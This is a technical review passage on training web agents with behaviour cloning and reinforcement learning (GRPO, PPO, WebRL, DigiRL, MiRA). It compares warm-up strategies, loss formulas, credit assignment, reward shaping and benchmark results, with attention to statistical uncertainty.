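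For the third version, a separate reasoning model received each demonstrated action and wrote a first-person explanation of why the agent might have chosen it. The original demonstrations had only a brief note, such as the name of the menu to click. The model trained on the longer explanations scored higher before reinforcement learning but improved less during it. Wei and colleagues suggest that it had learned fixed patterns of reasoning, which limited what it tried during reinforcement learning. They didn't test this directly, and the final scores differ by only about six of the 165 test tasks, so it isn't clear that the longer explanations produced a worse agent.

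Their larger model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama that reached 44.8%, is weaker evidence about warm-up because its reinforcement learning started from a checkpoint released by WebRL's developers, who had used additional GPT-4-generated data. Reinforcement learning alone therefore doesn't explain the gain over the 20.6% that the model reached after ordinary behaviour cloning.

Yang and colleagues got a different result when they skipped the warm-up. Their 4-billion-parameter model improved steadily on Online-Mind2Web and eventually reached about the same training reward as the version that had imitated 412 demonstrations, but its test success rate stayed about 10 percentage points lower. Most of its gains came on easy and medium tasks. On hard tasks, reinforcement learning added 2.3 points without a warm-up and 22.3 points with one. Hard tasks are where an untrained model would most often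 fail all five attempts, so this gap is roughly what one would expect if a shortage of mixed groups limits learning.

The two studies most likely differ because of their base models. Wei and colleagues' model solved 6.1% of its test tasks before any web training. Yang and colleagues started with Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, a newer model that reads screenshots and reasons before it acts, and it already solved 32.0% of Online-Mind2Web. The benchmarks are different, so these figures don't measure the difference in ability precisely. But a model that succeeds a third of the time has plenty to learn from, which may not be true at 6%.

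The reward probably helped too. Yang and colleagues give a −1 penalty for repeated malformed commands, so a group with no successful attempts can still contain different rewards, and the model can learn from it to write valid commands. Wei and colleagues give every failure 0, so their model got no such help with the problem they describe. Yang and colleagues also replaced uninformative groups with new ones. Training both base models with the same reward and tasks would separate these explanations, but nobody has done this.

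Skipping the warm-up can be better when the base model is good enough. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), a study of customer-support agents, found that reinforcement learning directly from an off-the-shelf model produced more text answers than starting from a model trained on a teacher's conversations, though it matched the customer's intent less well. The paper's hypothesis is that imitation passed on the teacher's preferences and later training only partly undid them. However, the reward scored individual claims in the answers, which gave the agent much more feedback than a single success or failure would.

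### How much imitation is too much

Yang and colleagues also compared three amounts of warm-up: one or three passes (epochs) through about 400 demonstrations, and three passes through 1,900. All three led to better agents than no warm-up. The model trained on 1,900 demonstrations started relatively strong, but it soon stopped improving and finished below the model given three passes through 400. The larger set was also less carefully selected, so it's unclear whether the quantity or the choice of demonstrations caused the problem. Yang and colleagues suggest both as possible causes.

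Other work has tested the amount of imitation training separately. *GUI Exploration Lab* started reinforcement learning after one to five epochs of imitation on the same data. The model trained for one epoch earned the lowest rewards at first and the highest at the end. The rewards were for individual clicks on simulated screens, so the result is only indirectly relevant to sparse rewards.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, tried a more extreme version with a 4-billion-parameter model and mathematics problems. They compared 2 epochs of imitation with 32 and measured the entropy of the model's output, which is high when the model spreads its probability over several possible next tokens and zero when it is certain of one. Average entropy was 0.184 after 2 epochs and 0.024 after 32. The model trained for 32 epochs did slightly better before reinforcement learning,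 averaging 11.8% against 10.8% on five mathematics tests, but worse afterwards, at 17.5% against 20.0%.

Low entropy matters because GRPO learns from differences between attempts. If a model makes nearly the same choices every time, its five attempts on a task will usually all succeed or all fail. Imitation can therefore raise the average success rate while making groups with both successes and failures rarer.

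Liu, Liu and colleagues partly reversed the damage by averaging the heavily trained model's weights with the original model's and resetting the few neurons that contributed most to its overconfidence. This lowered its mathematics average from 11.8% to 8.1%, but reinforcement learning then raised it to 19.7%, almost as high as the lightly trained model. The repaired model started with a lower score than the unrepaired one but finished with a higher one, which is good evidence that the starting score alone doesn't measure how ready a model is for reinforcement learning.

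Their results for agents are less clear. On τ-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark, heavy imitation lowered the final score on shop tasks from 78.3% to 70.3% but raised it on airline tasks from 16.1% to 19.9%. The paper describes the heavily trained model as worse on both, contrary to its reported airline scores.

Two other papers describe the same loss of variety. *E3-TIR* (2026) studied models that use tools while reasoning and found that those with an imitation stage started well but then stagnated. Their entropy fell sharply during reinforcement learning, and late in training their attempts formed fewer distinct clusters than those of models that skipped imitation. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) changes the imitation stage so that the model keeps several valid continuations open, and reports better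 results after reinforcement learning.

These results suggest that developers shouldn't keep training on demonstrations until the score stops rising, but they don't establish an ideal number of epochs for web agents. Thirty-two epochs is far more than the three that Yang and colleagues used, and most of the careful measurements come from mathematics.

### Choosing a starting point before the expensive stage

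A developer with several warmed-up models would like to choose one without running reinforcement learning on all of them. Kang and colleagues trained hundreds of models on mathematics to look for a predictor. The ordinary success rate was a mediocre one. When they varied the number of examples and epochs for a Llama model, the rank correlation between that rate and the final result was 0.75, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering.

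Pass@64, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in 64 attempts, had a correlation of 0.95. This fits the calculation above, because the chance of at least one success in $G$ attempts at a single task is $1-(1-p)^G$, which is the chance of a mixed group plus the small chance that every attempt succeeds. Pass@$k$ therefore counts tasks the model solves only some of the time, which are the tasks it can learn from.

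For web agents, 64 attempts per task would take a lot of time and compute. The loss on demonstrations held back from training takes less of both to measure, and it had a correlation of 0.94 in the same experiment. This loss rises when the model begins to memorise its training examples, even if the model's success rate is still improving. It is useful only for comparing models that imitated the same kind of data.

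Repeating the examples too few times also hurt. In most of Kang and colleagues' experiments, training for two epochs on half the examples gave a better final model than training for one epoch on all of them.

In *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO*, Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026) propose a different check and test it on a web agent. They measure the warmed-up agent's success rate with greedy decoding, where it always writes its most probable next token, and with sampling, where it chooses tokens at random according to their probabilities. They argue that reinforcement learning, which uses sampled attempts, can help only if sampling already succeeds more often than greedy decoding.

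On 11 MiniWoB tasks, one web agent succeeded 49.1% of the time with greedy decoding and 32% to 38% with sampling. None of 18 reinforcement-learning runs produced a clear improvement. The researchers then chose ten tasks on which sampling did better, and reinforcement learning with the same method raised greedy success from 20% to 42%.

The check requires few resources and seems worth running, but the evidence doesn't support such a strict rule. Reinforcement learning raises the sampled success rate directly, so that rate could exceed the original greedy one. The first test also had only 55 attempts per model, and its best result was a gain of 3.6 points with an uncertainty range of 0 to 11, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement.

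### Why developers don't just keep imitating

Once an agent sometimes succeeds, it can learn by imitating its own successes, as the PAE agents described earlier did. This is called filtered behaviour cloning.

Filtered cloning did much worse than reinforcement learning in direct comparisons. For Wei and colleagues' Llama model, it reached 23.0%, barely above the 20.6% from ordinary cloning. Yang and colleagues applied it to their warmed-up 4-billion-parameter agent on live websites. The agent's test success rate fell steadily to below 30%, while the agent trained with GRPO climbed above 50%. The cloning run also lacked the step that discards uninformative groups, so the two runs differed in more than the loss.

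A plausible explanation is that filtered cloning discards failed attempts, so it makes the actions in successful attempts more probable but never directly penalises the actions that led to failure. It also keeps training on tasks the agent already solves every time. These tasks supply the most successes, but the agent has the least left to learn from them.

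## Running multi-turn reinforcement learning on the success signal

GRPO learns from failed attempts as well as successful ones. Most earlier work applied it to problems such as mathematics, where an attempt is a single answer. Wei and colleagues extended it to attempts with many steps and called the result multi-turn GRPO.

### One round of training

Yang and colleagues run each round on live websites as follows:

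1. The software draws a task from the pool of about 2,200.
2. It opens five isolated browsers on the task's start page, and the current model works in each one independently. Because the model samples its tokens, the attempts usually go different ways.
3. Each attempt ends when the agent calls "done", reaches the step limit or hits an error. The success check gives it a reward of 1, 0 or −1.
4. If all five rewards are the same, the software discards the group. Otherwise it calculates an advantage for each attempt, which measures how much better or worse the attempt did than the rest of the group.
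5. Once there are 48 usable groups (240 attempts), training goes through them twice and adjusts the probability of the tokens that the agent wrote at every step.
6. The updated model takes over, and the next round begins with new attempts.

The main run had 90 rounds with a limit of 15 steps per attempt, followed by 50 rounds with a limit of 30. These rounds used between 40% and 62% of the 54,000 attempts, depending on whether that total includes the last 50 rounds. Most of the unused attempts were presumably in groups where every attempt got the same reward.

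Live browsing is slow, so Yang and colleagues run 80 to 100 browsers at once and stop any attempt after ten minutes. Wei and colleagues also run parallel browsers, each with its own cookies, on their self-hosted sites. However, *WEBSERV* points out that these browsers share one web server, so the attempts can interfere with each other and make training unstable. For example, if one attempt deletes a post that a second needs to edit, the second fails however well the agent acts.

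Collecting new attempts every round takes a lot of resources, but it keeps the training data relevant to the current model. Wei and colleagues give the example of an agent that must log out of an account and later edit the user's profile. If the stored attempts come from an older version that never logged out, they contain no examples of logging back in. An agent that trains on new attempts encounters the login page as soon as it starts logging out.

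### From rewards to advantages

The advantage of attempt $i$ is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

Suppose one of five attempts to buy the sofa succeeds, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.2 and their population standard deviation is 0.4. The successful attempt gets an advantage of $(1-0.2)/0.4 = +2.0$, and each failed attempt gets $(0-0.2)/0.4 = -0.5$.

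If four attempts succeed, the mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is again 0.4. Each success gets +0.5, and the one failure gets −2.0.

| Successes out of 5 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.00 | −0.50 |
| 2 | +1.22 | −0.82 |
| 3 | +0.82 | −1.22 |
| 4 | +0.50 | −2.00 |

The rarer outcome always gets the larger weight, so a success on a task the agent usually fails has a strong effect on the model, as does a failure on a task it usually completes.

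Yang and colleagues' reward of −1 for malformed commands can reinforce failed attempts. If four attempts fail with valid commands and the fifth ends in repeated malformed ones, the mean reward is −0.2. After normalization, the malformed attempt gets −2.0 and the other four get +0.5 each. This teaches the agent to write valid commands, but it also makes the actions in those four failed attempts slightly more probable.

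Every step in an attempt gets the same advantage, so training reinforces even the pointless steps in a successful attempt. These errors partly average out over many groups, because pointless steps also occur in failed attempts.

### The multi-turn GRPO objective

Training adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to reduce this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\frac{1}{K_{i,t}}\sum_{k=1}^{K_{i,t}}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t,k}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t,k},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big].$$

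The group has $G$ attempts. Attempt $i$ has $T_i$ steps, and the agent's reply at step $t$ has $K_{i,t}$ tokens. As in behaviour cloning, a mask leaves out the web-page tokens.

The probability ratio $\rho$ compares the model that training is adjusting with the version that made the attempt:

$$\rho_{i,t,k} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t,k} \mid h_{i,t},\, y_{i,t,1}, \dots, y_{i,t,k-1})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_{i,t,k} \mid h_{i,t},\, y_{i,t,1}, \dots, y_{i,t,k-1})}.$$

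At the start of a round the two versions are identical, so every ratio is 1 and the first update is the behaviour-cloning update multiplied by the advantage. An attempt with an advantage of +2.0 has twice the effect of an ordinary demonstration, and one with −0.5 has half the effect in the opposite direction. As training continues on the same attempts, the model changes and the ratios move away from 1.

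Clipping limits how much the model can reduce the loss on one batch of attempts. Suppose the old model gave a token a probability of 0.10 and the attempt's advantage is positive. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, raising the probability above 0.12 doesn't reduce the loss further. If the advantage is negative, the same is true of lowering it below 0.08. The minimum in the formula keeps the correction active when the probability has moved the wrong way, such as when a token from a successful attempt has become less probable. The probability can still move past these thresholds, because updates for other tokens also affect it.

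Wei and colleagues set the limit at 20% in both directions. Yang and colleagues allow increases of up to 28%, which gives rare but successful actions slightly more room to become common.

Vattikonda and colleagues define the ratio for a whole action instead of a single token. This makes clipping much stricter, because the ratio for an action is the product of its tokens' ratios. If each of 30 tokens becomes 1% more probable, the action becomes about 35% more probable and exceeds the clipping limit.

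The last term, the KL penalty, discourages the model from moving far from a reference model, usually the one that reinforcement learning started from. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over what the current model writes, and it is zero if the two models behave identically. Wei and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001, which makes the penalty very weak. Even a large divergence of 1 per token would add a penalty of only 0.001, while the advantages in the table are between 0.5 and 2.

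Yang and colleagues leave out the penalty, as do Vattikonda and colleagues. In Vattikonda and colleagues' early experiments, the penalty made training slower and more expensive without improving the results.

### Why the number of steps matters

The loss divides by $K_{i,t}$ so that a long piece of reasoning doesn't count more than a short reply, and by $T_i$ so that each attempt has the same total weight however many steps it took.

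Yang and colleagues keep the division by tokens but drop the division by steps. Suppose two successful attempts at different tasks both have an advantage of +2.0, one with 5 steps and one with 20. Dividing by steps gives each step of the short attempt a weight of 0.4 and each step of the long one a weight of 0.1. Without that division, every step has a weight of 2.0. Hard tasks usually take more steps, so dividing by steps would make the model learn least from each step on the tasks where it most needs to improve.

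The change also makes long failures count more, so a failed 30-step attempt now has six times the total effect of a failed five-step one. This may have helped shorten the agent's average attempt, which fell from 14.0 steps to 8.9 during training. But an agent that gets better at web tasks would probably need fewer steps anyway, and Yang and colleagues' ablations of the algorithm don't test this change.

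### Keeping long histories manageable

The history $h_{i,t}$ grows with every step, and an attempt with 30 full screenshots can exceed even a 64,000-token limit. Wei and colleagues save space by replacing old pages with placeholders, but this removes details the agent may still need, such as a price it read three pages ago, unless the agent wrote them down. They therefore prompt the agent to record useful information in a line that starts with "# Note".

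Yang and colleagues' agent sees only the latest screenshot, so it uses its earlier reasoning as memory. This works because the reasoning usually mentions what the agent saw and what it planned to do next. The browser's notes matter because one reply can contain several actions, and the agent may need to know which of them failed.

Training has to use the same shortened history, because the probability ratio is meaningful only if both versions of the model receive the same input. An old page has been dropped by step 10, so the input at that step isn't just the input at step 9 with more text at the end. Yang and colleagues therefore treat a ten-step attempt as ten training examples, each with the history the agent had at that step.

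### Filtered behaviour cloning and advantage-weighted regression

Several earlier methods also learn from a success signal but make less use of failures. Filtered behaviour cloning, the simplest, has the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FBC}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\mathbf{1}[R(\tau)=1]\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\Big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[R(\tau)=1]$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. In effect, every success gets an advantage of +1 and every failure gets 0.

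Filtered cloning is close to reinforcement learning. REINFORCE, a classic reinforcement-learning method, weights each action by the reward of the whole attempt. If failed attempts earn 0 and the method subtracts no average reward, those attempts have no effect, and the update is the same as in filtered cloning. Bai and colleagues give this description of the update that improved their WebGym agent on unfamiliar websites.

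So filtered cloning can work, although it made Yang and colleagues' agent steadily worse on the test tasks, despite a competitive training reward at first. One possible reason for the difference is that WebGym has more than a hundred times as many tasks, so its agent had less opportunity to keep imitating its own solutions to the same ones. Neither study tests this explanation, and the models and training details also differ.

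Advantage-weighted regression imitates all the stored attempts but gives more weight to the better actions. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\nu}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \exp(A(s,a)/\beta)\big],$$

where $\nu$ is the collection of past experience and $\beta$ controls how strongly the weights differ. With $\beta = 1$, an action with an advantage of +1 has a weight of 2.7 and one with −1 has a weight of 0.37. The weights are never negative, so the method still imitates bad actions a little. A separate model usually estimates how good each situation is, and the advantage is measured against that estimate.

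### DigiRL

*DigiRL* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) trains a 1.3-billion-parameter agent to operate Android phones. Many of the tasks involve shopping websites, such as searching for a product and selecting the first result. The method builds on advantage-weighted regression, but instead of using exponential weights, it has the agent either imitate an action or ignore it.

Two value models make the choice. One predicts the chance of success from the task alone. Subtracting this prediction from the actual reward gives the highest score to successes on hard tasks, and the method keeps the attempts with the highest scores. The other model predicts the chance of success from the current situation, $V(s_h)$, and estimates the advantage of each step. For a successful attempt with $H$ steps, the advantage of a step before the last is

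$$A_h = \lambda^{H-h} + (1-\lambda^{H-h})\big(V(s_{h+1}) - V(s_h)\big).$$

Because $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1, steps near the end get most of their credit from the final success. Earlier steps get credit mainly if they raised the predicted chance of success. The agent imitates only steps whose advantage is above $1/H$. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5 and a click ten steps before the end lowers the predicted chance from 0.5 to 0.4. The click's advantage is about −0.1, so the agent doesn't imitate it even though the attempt succeeded.

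On web-shopping tasks, imitating human demonstrations gave a success rate of 17.7%, filtered cloning reached 57.8%, and DigiRL reached 67.2%. Most of the improvement therefore came from practice with a success signal, and the value models added less. The filtered cloning and DigiRL figures are each averages of only two runs.

The experiment also showed that an agent's success rate can fall within days as live websites and apps change. Bai, Zhou and colleagues trained an agent in early June 2024 and tested it again from 7 to 11 June. Its success rate gradually fell, while a copy that continued to train kept its performance.

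### WebRL

DigiRL practises on a fixed set of tasks, many of which may be too hard for the agent to learn from. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WebRL*, generate new tasks instead. Training on WebArena's sites proceeds in phases:

1. A language model writes variations of the tasks that the agent failed in the previous phase.
2. A value model predicts the agent's chance of success on each new task. The system keeps predictions between 0.05 and 0.75, and people then remove impossible tasks.
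3. The agent attempts the tasks that remain.
4. A trained 8-billion-parameter judge reads the task, the list of actions and the final page. It marks an attempt as successful if it gives "YES" a higher probability than "NO".
5. Training updates the agent on the new attempts and on selected successes from earlier phases.

The judge is necessary because new tasks have no rule-based checks. It agreed with human labels on 79.4% of 100 attempts, compared with 71.2% for GPT-4 Turbo given the same input. About one reward in five was therefore wrong, yet the agent still improved a great deal.

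WebRL's update also uses failures. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)} - A(s,a)\right)^2\right],$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model from the previous phase. The loss is smallest when the new probability is $\exp(A/\beta)$ times the old one. With $\beta = 1$, an action with an advantage of +0.5 should become 1.65 times as probable, and one with −0.5 should fall to 0.61 times its old probability. A larger $\beta$ keeps the new model closer to the old one.

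The stored successes help the agent retain what it learned in earlier phases. WebRL reuses only actions with a perplexity between $1/0.95$ and $1/0.5$, which roughly means that the current model gives each token a probability between 50% and 95%. In a test on one phase, this range gave a success rate of 31.5%, compared with 29.1% when training reused everything and 23.0% when it reused only the least familiar actions. The first two results differ by four test tasks, so only the lower success rate from reusing the least familiar actions is reasonably clear.

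Qi and colleagues also report that performance declined over time without the stored successes, and that the agent did worse when they replaced the KL-constrained update with ordinary imitation. Ordinary imitation doesn't use failures, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from staying close to the previous model and how much from learning from failures.

The WebRL agent got stuck less often than agents trained only by imitation, which often repeated "Scroll Down" without making progress. When a map search for "Pharmacy near CMU within a 20-minute walking distance" failed, the WebRL agent learned to search for "Pharmacy near CMU" instead.

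### Comparing the methods on WebArena-Lite

All of these scores are for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on WebArena-Lite's 165 test tasks. Qi and colleagues reported the first five, and Wei and colleagues reported the last, for their system WebAgent-R1.

| Method | What happens to failed attempts | Success rate | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | there are none | 20.6% | 34 |
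| Filtered behaviour cloning | ignored | 23.0% | 38 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | imitated with less weight | 28.5% | 47 |
| DigiRL | mostly ignored | 30.3% | 50 |
| WebRL | can make actions less probable | 42.4% | 70 |
| WebAgent-R1 | make actions less probable | 44.8% | 74 |

The two methods that can penalise actions from failed attempts did best. This fits the argument for using failures, but WebRL also used new tasks and a different update, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of using failures.

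With so few test tasks, chance has a large effect on the scores. If an agent has a success rate $p$ on $n$ tasks, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For WebAgent-R1 it is

$$\sqrt{0.448 \times 0.552 / 165} \approx 0.039,$$

or 3.9 percentage points. The gap between WebRL and WebAgent-R1 is only 2.4 points, or four tasks. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the gap would be about 5.5 points.

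WebRL and WebAgent-R1 attempted the same tasks, which can make a comparison more precise. WebRL solved three more tasks on the discussion site, while WebAgent-R1 solved ten more across the code-hosting, store-management and shopping sites. Their results therefore differed on at least 13 tasks, so the standard error of the gap is at least 2.2 points. Even if the standard error is that low, a gap of 2.4 points isn't decisive, and training either agent again would add further variation. By contrast, the 12-point gap between DigiRL and WebRL is more than twice its standard error of about 5 points.

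A bigger problem with comparing the last two rows as competing methods is that Wei and colleagues started their Llama run from a WebRL checkpoint and don't specify which one. If it was the finished agent, their training added only four solved tasks. Their 3-billion-parameter Qwen model is better evidence for multi-turn GRPO, because it started from behaviour cloning and solved 23 more tasks after reinforcement learning.

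WebAgent-R1 is simpler because its reinforcement learning needs no generated tasks, trained judge or stored attempts. It still needs a self-hosted site with reliable rules for checking task success, whereas a trained judge also works without such rules.

WebRL's recipe also worked on other models. It raised the success rate of a 9-billion-parameter GLM-4 model from 22.4% after imitation to 43.0%, and that of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 23.0% to 49.1%. After imitation alone, the larger Llama model did only slightly better than the smaller one (23.0% against 20.6%), so training quality seems to have mattered more than size here.

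### Results on live websites

Yang and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter agent improved on all three live benchmarks at both stages of training:

| Stage | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 52.6% | 32.0% | 33.3% | 39.3% |
| After 412 demonstrations | 60.2% | 47.0% | 48.7% | 52.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 74.1% | 67.0% | 64.0% | 68.4% |

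Imitation added 12.7 points on average and reinforcement learning added another 16.4. The gains from reinforcement learning were largest on Online-Mind2Web and DeepShop, where tasks usually take more steps than on WebVoyager. These gains are far larger than the sampling error.

Yang and colleagues estimate that reinforcement learning took about 300 hours on Nvidia B200 chips, an amount of compute that many university groups can obtain. MolmoWeb-8B, which learned from more than 278,000 examples without reinforcement learning, averaged 51.9% on the same benchmarks, almost exactly what Yang and colleagues' agent scored after imitating 412 demonstrations. The MolmoWeb figures come from another paper, and the websites may have changed between the two evaluations, but that would not easily explain the 16-point difference after reinforcement learning.

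Doubling the model's size made almost no difference to the final score, although the larger model started ahead. An 8-billion-parameter version began at 48.0%, reached 56.7% after imitation and finished at 68.7%. Blocked pages and judge errors may limit both agents, in which case a better model wouldn't help much.

Reinforcement learning also led the agent to take fewer steps but write more at some of them, such as when it summarised what it had tried or worked out why a page was blocking it. The share of steps spent diagnosing such blocks rose from 14.2% to 23.7%. Wei and colleagues' agents instead took more steps at first, as they learned basic skills, then fewer as they became more efficient.

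### PPO and training at ByteDance

The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes ByteDance's computer-use agent. The model has 230 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active at a time, so it is far larger than the other agents here. ByteDance trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older method from which GRPO takes its clipped ratio.

PPO gets its advantages from a value model instead of a group average. The value model predicts the final reward from the history so far. If a click raises the prediction from 0.3 to 0.6, that click can get a positive advantage even if the rest of the attempt went badly. GRPO can't distinguish good actions from bad ones within an attempt, but it doesn't require training a second model.

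An inaccurate value model can cause training to reinforce the wrong actions. In ByteDance's early experiments, the value model's predictions were often negatively correlated with the actual rewards, so it tended to predict higher rewards for worse attempts. The team fixed this by first training the value model on attempts from an unchanging agent until its predictions were reliable. The agent then earned higher rewards throughout training.

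ByteDance found that PPO gave higher and steadier training rewards than GRPO, which is evidence that a value model can be worth training in a large system. But the published comparison covers only training rewards from preliminary experiments, so it doesn't show how much PPO improved the finished agent, or whether a small team with a small model would see the same benefit.

The training tasks included general ones on 690 websites. UI-TARS-2 itself judged attempts at these from their text and last five screenshots. On 300 attempts with human labels, its F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) was 83.8%, and it fairly often marked failed attempts as successes. The team suggests that training worked anyway because a failed attempt can still contain many correct steps worth reinforcing.

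ByteDance also repeats the whole sequence of imitation and reinforcement learning. The agent's good attempts become demonstrations for the next cycle, and weaker ones go into an earlier, broader stage of training. People also watch the agent work and replace a proposed action when they have a better one. In each cycle, the team trains separate specialists for areas such as information-seeking, general web tasks and games, then averages their weights to produce one agent.

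In the final cycle, reinforcement learning raised the success rate on Online-Mind2Web from 83.7% to 88.2%. The benchmark has 300 tasks, so this gap is only about 1.6 standard errors and could be partly luck. The gain probably also understates reinforcement learning's overall contribution, because the model that scored 83.7% had already imitated successful attempts by agents from earlier cycles. The same training raised the score on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, from 64.6% to 73.3%, although most of the practice was in a browser.

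Yang and colleagues list UI-TARS-2's weights, training data and code as unreleased, so outside researchers can't repeat the comparison between PPO and GRPO. They have even less information about the browser agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

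## Finding which steps earned the reward

GRPO gives every step in an attempt the same advantage, so it doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones within that attempt. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps contributed to success or failure.

Suppose the agent takes ten steps in an attempt to add the sofa to the cart. In the first nine it finds the category, sets the right filters, opens the right product and selects the right options. In the tenth it ends the attempt without pressing "Add to Cart". If exactly one of the other four attempts in the group succeeded, the failed attempt has an advantage of −0.5, and training makes all ten actions less probable, including the nine good ones. The successful attempt may have included three pointless clicks on a size guide. Its advantage is +2.0, so training makes those clicks more probable.

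These errors tend to average out, but only over many attempts. Suppose the right filter raises the chance of success from 20% to 30%. Detecting that difference at two standard errors takes about 150 attempts with the filter and 150 without it. If the gain is half as large, it takes about 600 of each. Yang and colleagues' run on live websites averaged only about 25 attempts per task, so an agent has to learn mostly from similar decisions on different tasks.

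Longer tasks make the problem worse. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic ESOpt*, point out that the update contains one term per step, each multiplied by the same final reward. If the terms are roughly uncorrelated and no single action has much influence on the outcome, the variance of the update grows in proportion to the number of steps. A 30-step task would then need about three times as many attempts as a 10-step task for an equally precise update. Each attempt is also three times as long, so the agent would take about nine times as many steps in total.

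### Rewarding milestones

One remedy is to reward the agent for progress before the task ends. Wang, Gooding and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced a method of this kind, called MiRA, in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (March 2026), which they revised that November as *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents*. They had found that between 42% and 49% of the failures of several untrained and imitation-trained agents on WebArena came from getting stuck midway, usually by repeating the same actions.

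MiRA builds on WebRL and keeps its judge model and its update rule. It adds the milestones as follows:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro receives the task and a screenshot of the start page, and divides the task into four milestones. If the user wants the total of an invoice, the milestones are to open the invoices section, search for the invoice, open it and find the total.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro also reads recorded attempts and marks the step at which the agent reached each milestone.
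3. A program converts these marks into a progress label for every step, which rises evenly from 0 to 1.
4. A 12-billion-parameter model, the potential critic, learns to predict the label from the agent's past actions and the current page.
5. During reinforcement learning, the agent earns a small reward when the predicted progress rises and loses some when it falls.

In one example with three milestones, the agent reaches the first at step 2 and the second at step 4, so the label is 1/6 at step 1 and 1/2 at step 3. The agent reaches the last milestone at step 6, then checks the result and ends the attempt at step 9. The program spreads the last third of the progress over steps 5 to 9, so the steps after the last milestone also count as progress.

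The milestones are a useful but imperfect guide to success. Of the attempts that reached every milestone, 79% succeeded, but only 60% of successful attempts reached every milestone, because the agent sometimes found another valid route or the checker missed a milestone. The share of milestones reached is a better guide than whether all of them were reached. In a random pair of one success and one failure, the success had reached a larger share of its milestones about 84% of the time, with ties counted as half.

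The potential critic is trained only on successful attempts, which keeps its estimates of progress close to what leads to success. But its training data includes few examples of an agent taking all the usual steps with the wrong product, so the critic may give such an attempt a high score.

### When shaping leaves the best policy unchanged

Adding rewards for progress is called reward shaping, and it can easily change what the agent learns to do. If the agent earned 0.25 every time it opened the cart, it could collect more reward by opening the cart repeatedly than by finishing the task.

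Potential-based shaping avoids this by rewarding changes in a score. Let $\Phi(s)$, the potential, measure how far along the task is in state $s$. The shaped reward is

$$r'_t = r_t + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the original reward and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. When we add up the discounted rewards over an attempt of $T$ steps, almost all the potentials cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r'_t \;=\; \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t \;+\; \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) \;-\; \Phi(s_0).$$

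Every attempt at the task starts with the same potential, $\Phi(s_0)$. If the potential is zero once an attempt has ended, shaping lowers every attempt's total reward by that amount, so the best policy stays the best. This also requires that the potential depends only on the state and the task, and that the shaping term uses the same discount factor as the rest of the training.

MiRA's reward is slightly different:

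$$r'_t = r_t + w\,\big[P(s_{t+1}) - P(s_t)\big],$$

where $P$ is the critic's prediction and $w$ sets the strength of the shaping. The formula has no $\gamma$, although MiRA discounts later rewards with $\gamma = 0.9$. Suppose the agent moves from a page with a score of 0.25 to one with 0.50, then returns, and the critic gives the first page its old score again. The agent gains 0.25 and then loses 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, so going back and forth earns a small profit.

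In the March version, Wang and colleagues wrote that the shaping would not bias the agent away from completing the task. In the November version, they stated that this guarantee doesn't apply to MiRA, because the discount is missing and because they train the model that predicts final success separately, on unshaped outcomes. The method and main results stayed the same, but without the guarantee, the case for MiRA now depends on its experiments.

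### How much MiRA improved the agent

Both versions report that Gemma3-12B, an open 12-billion-parameter model, went from 6.4% to 43.0% on WebArena-Lite. Imitation alone brought the model to 30.9%, and WebRL's method, with the same starting point and the same amount of practice, brought it to 35.1%. MiRA without the potential critic also levelled off at about 35%. The milestones therefore account for roughly 8 of the 36.6 points gained.

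With 165 test tasks, a gap of 8 points could be partly luck. The November version adds a test on all 812 WebArena tasks, where imitation scored 18.8%, WebRL 24.0% and MiRA 30.4%. MiRA's lead over WebRL in this test is almost three standard errors. That is much better evidence, although the agent practised on the same websites. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, MiRA led by only 41.2% to 38.8% on WebArena-Lite, which isn't decisive.

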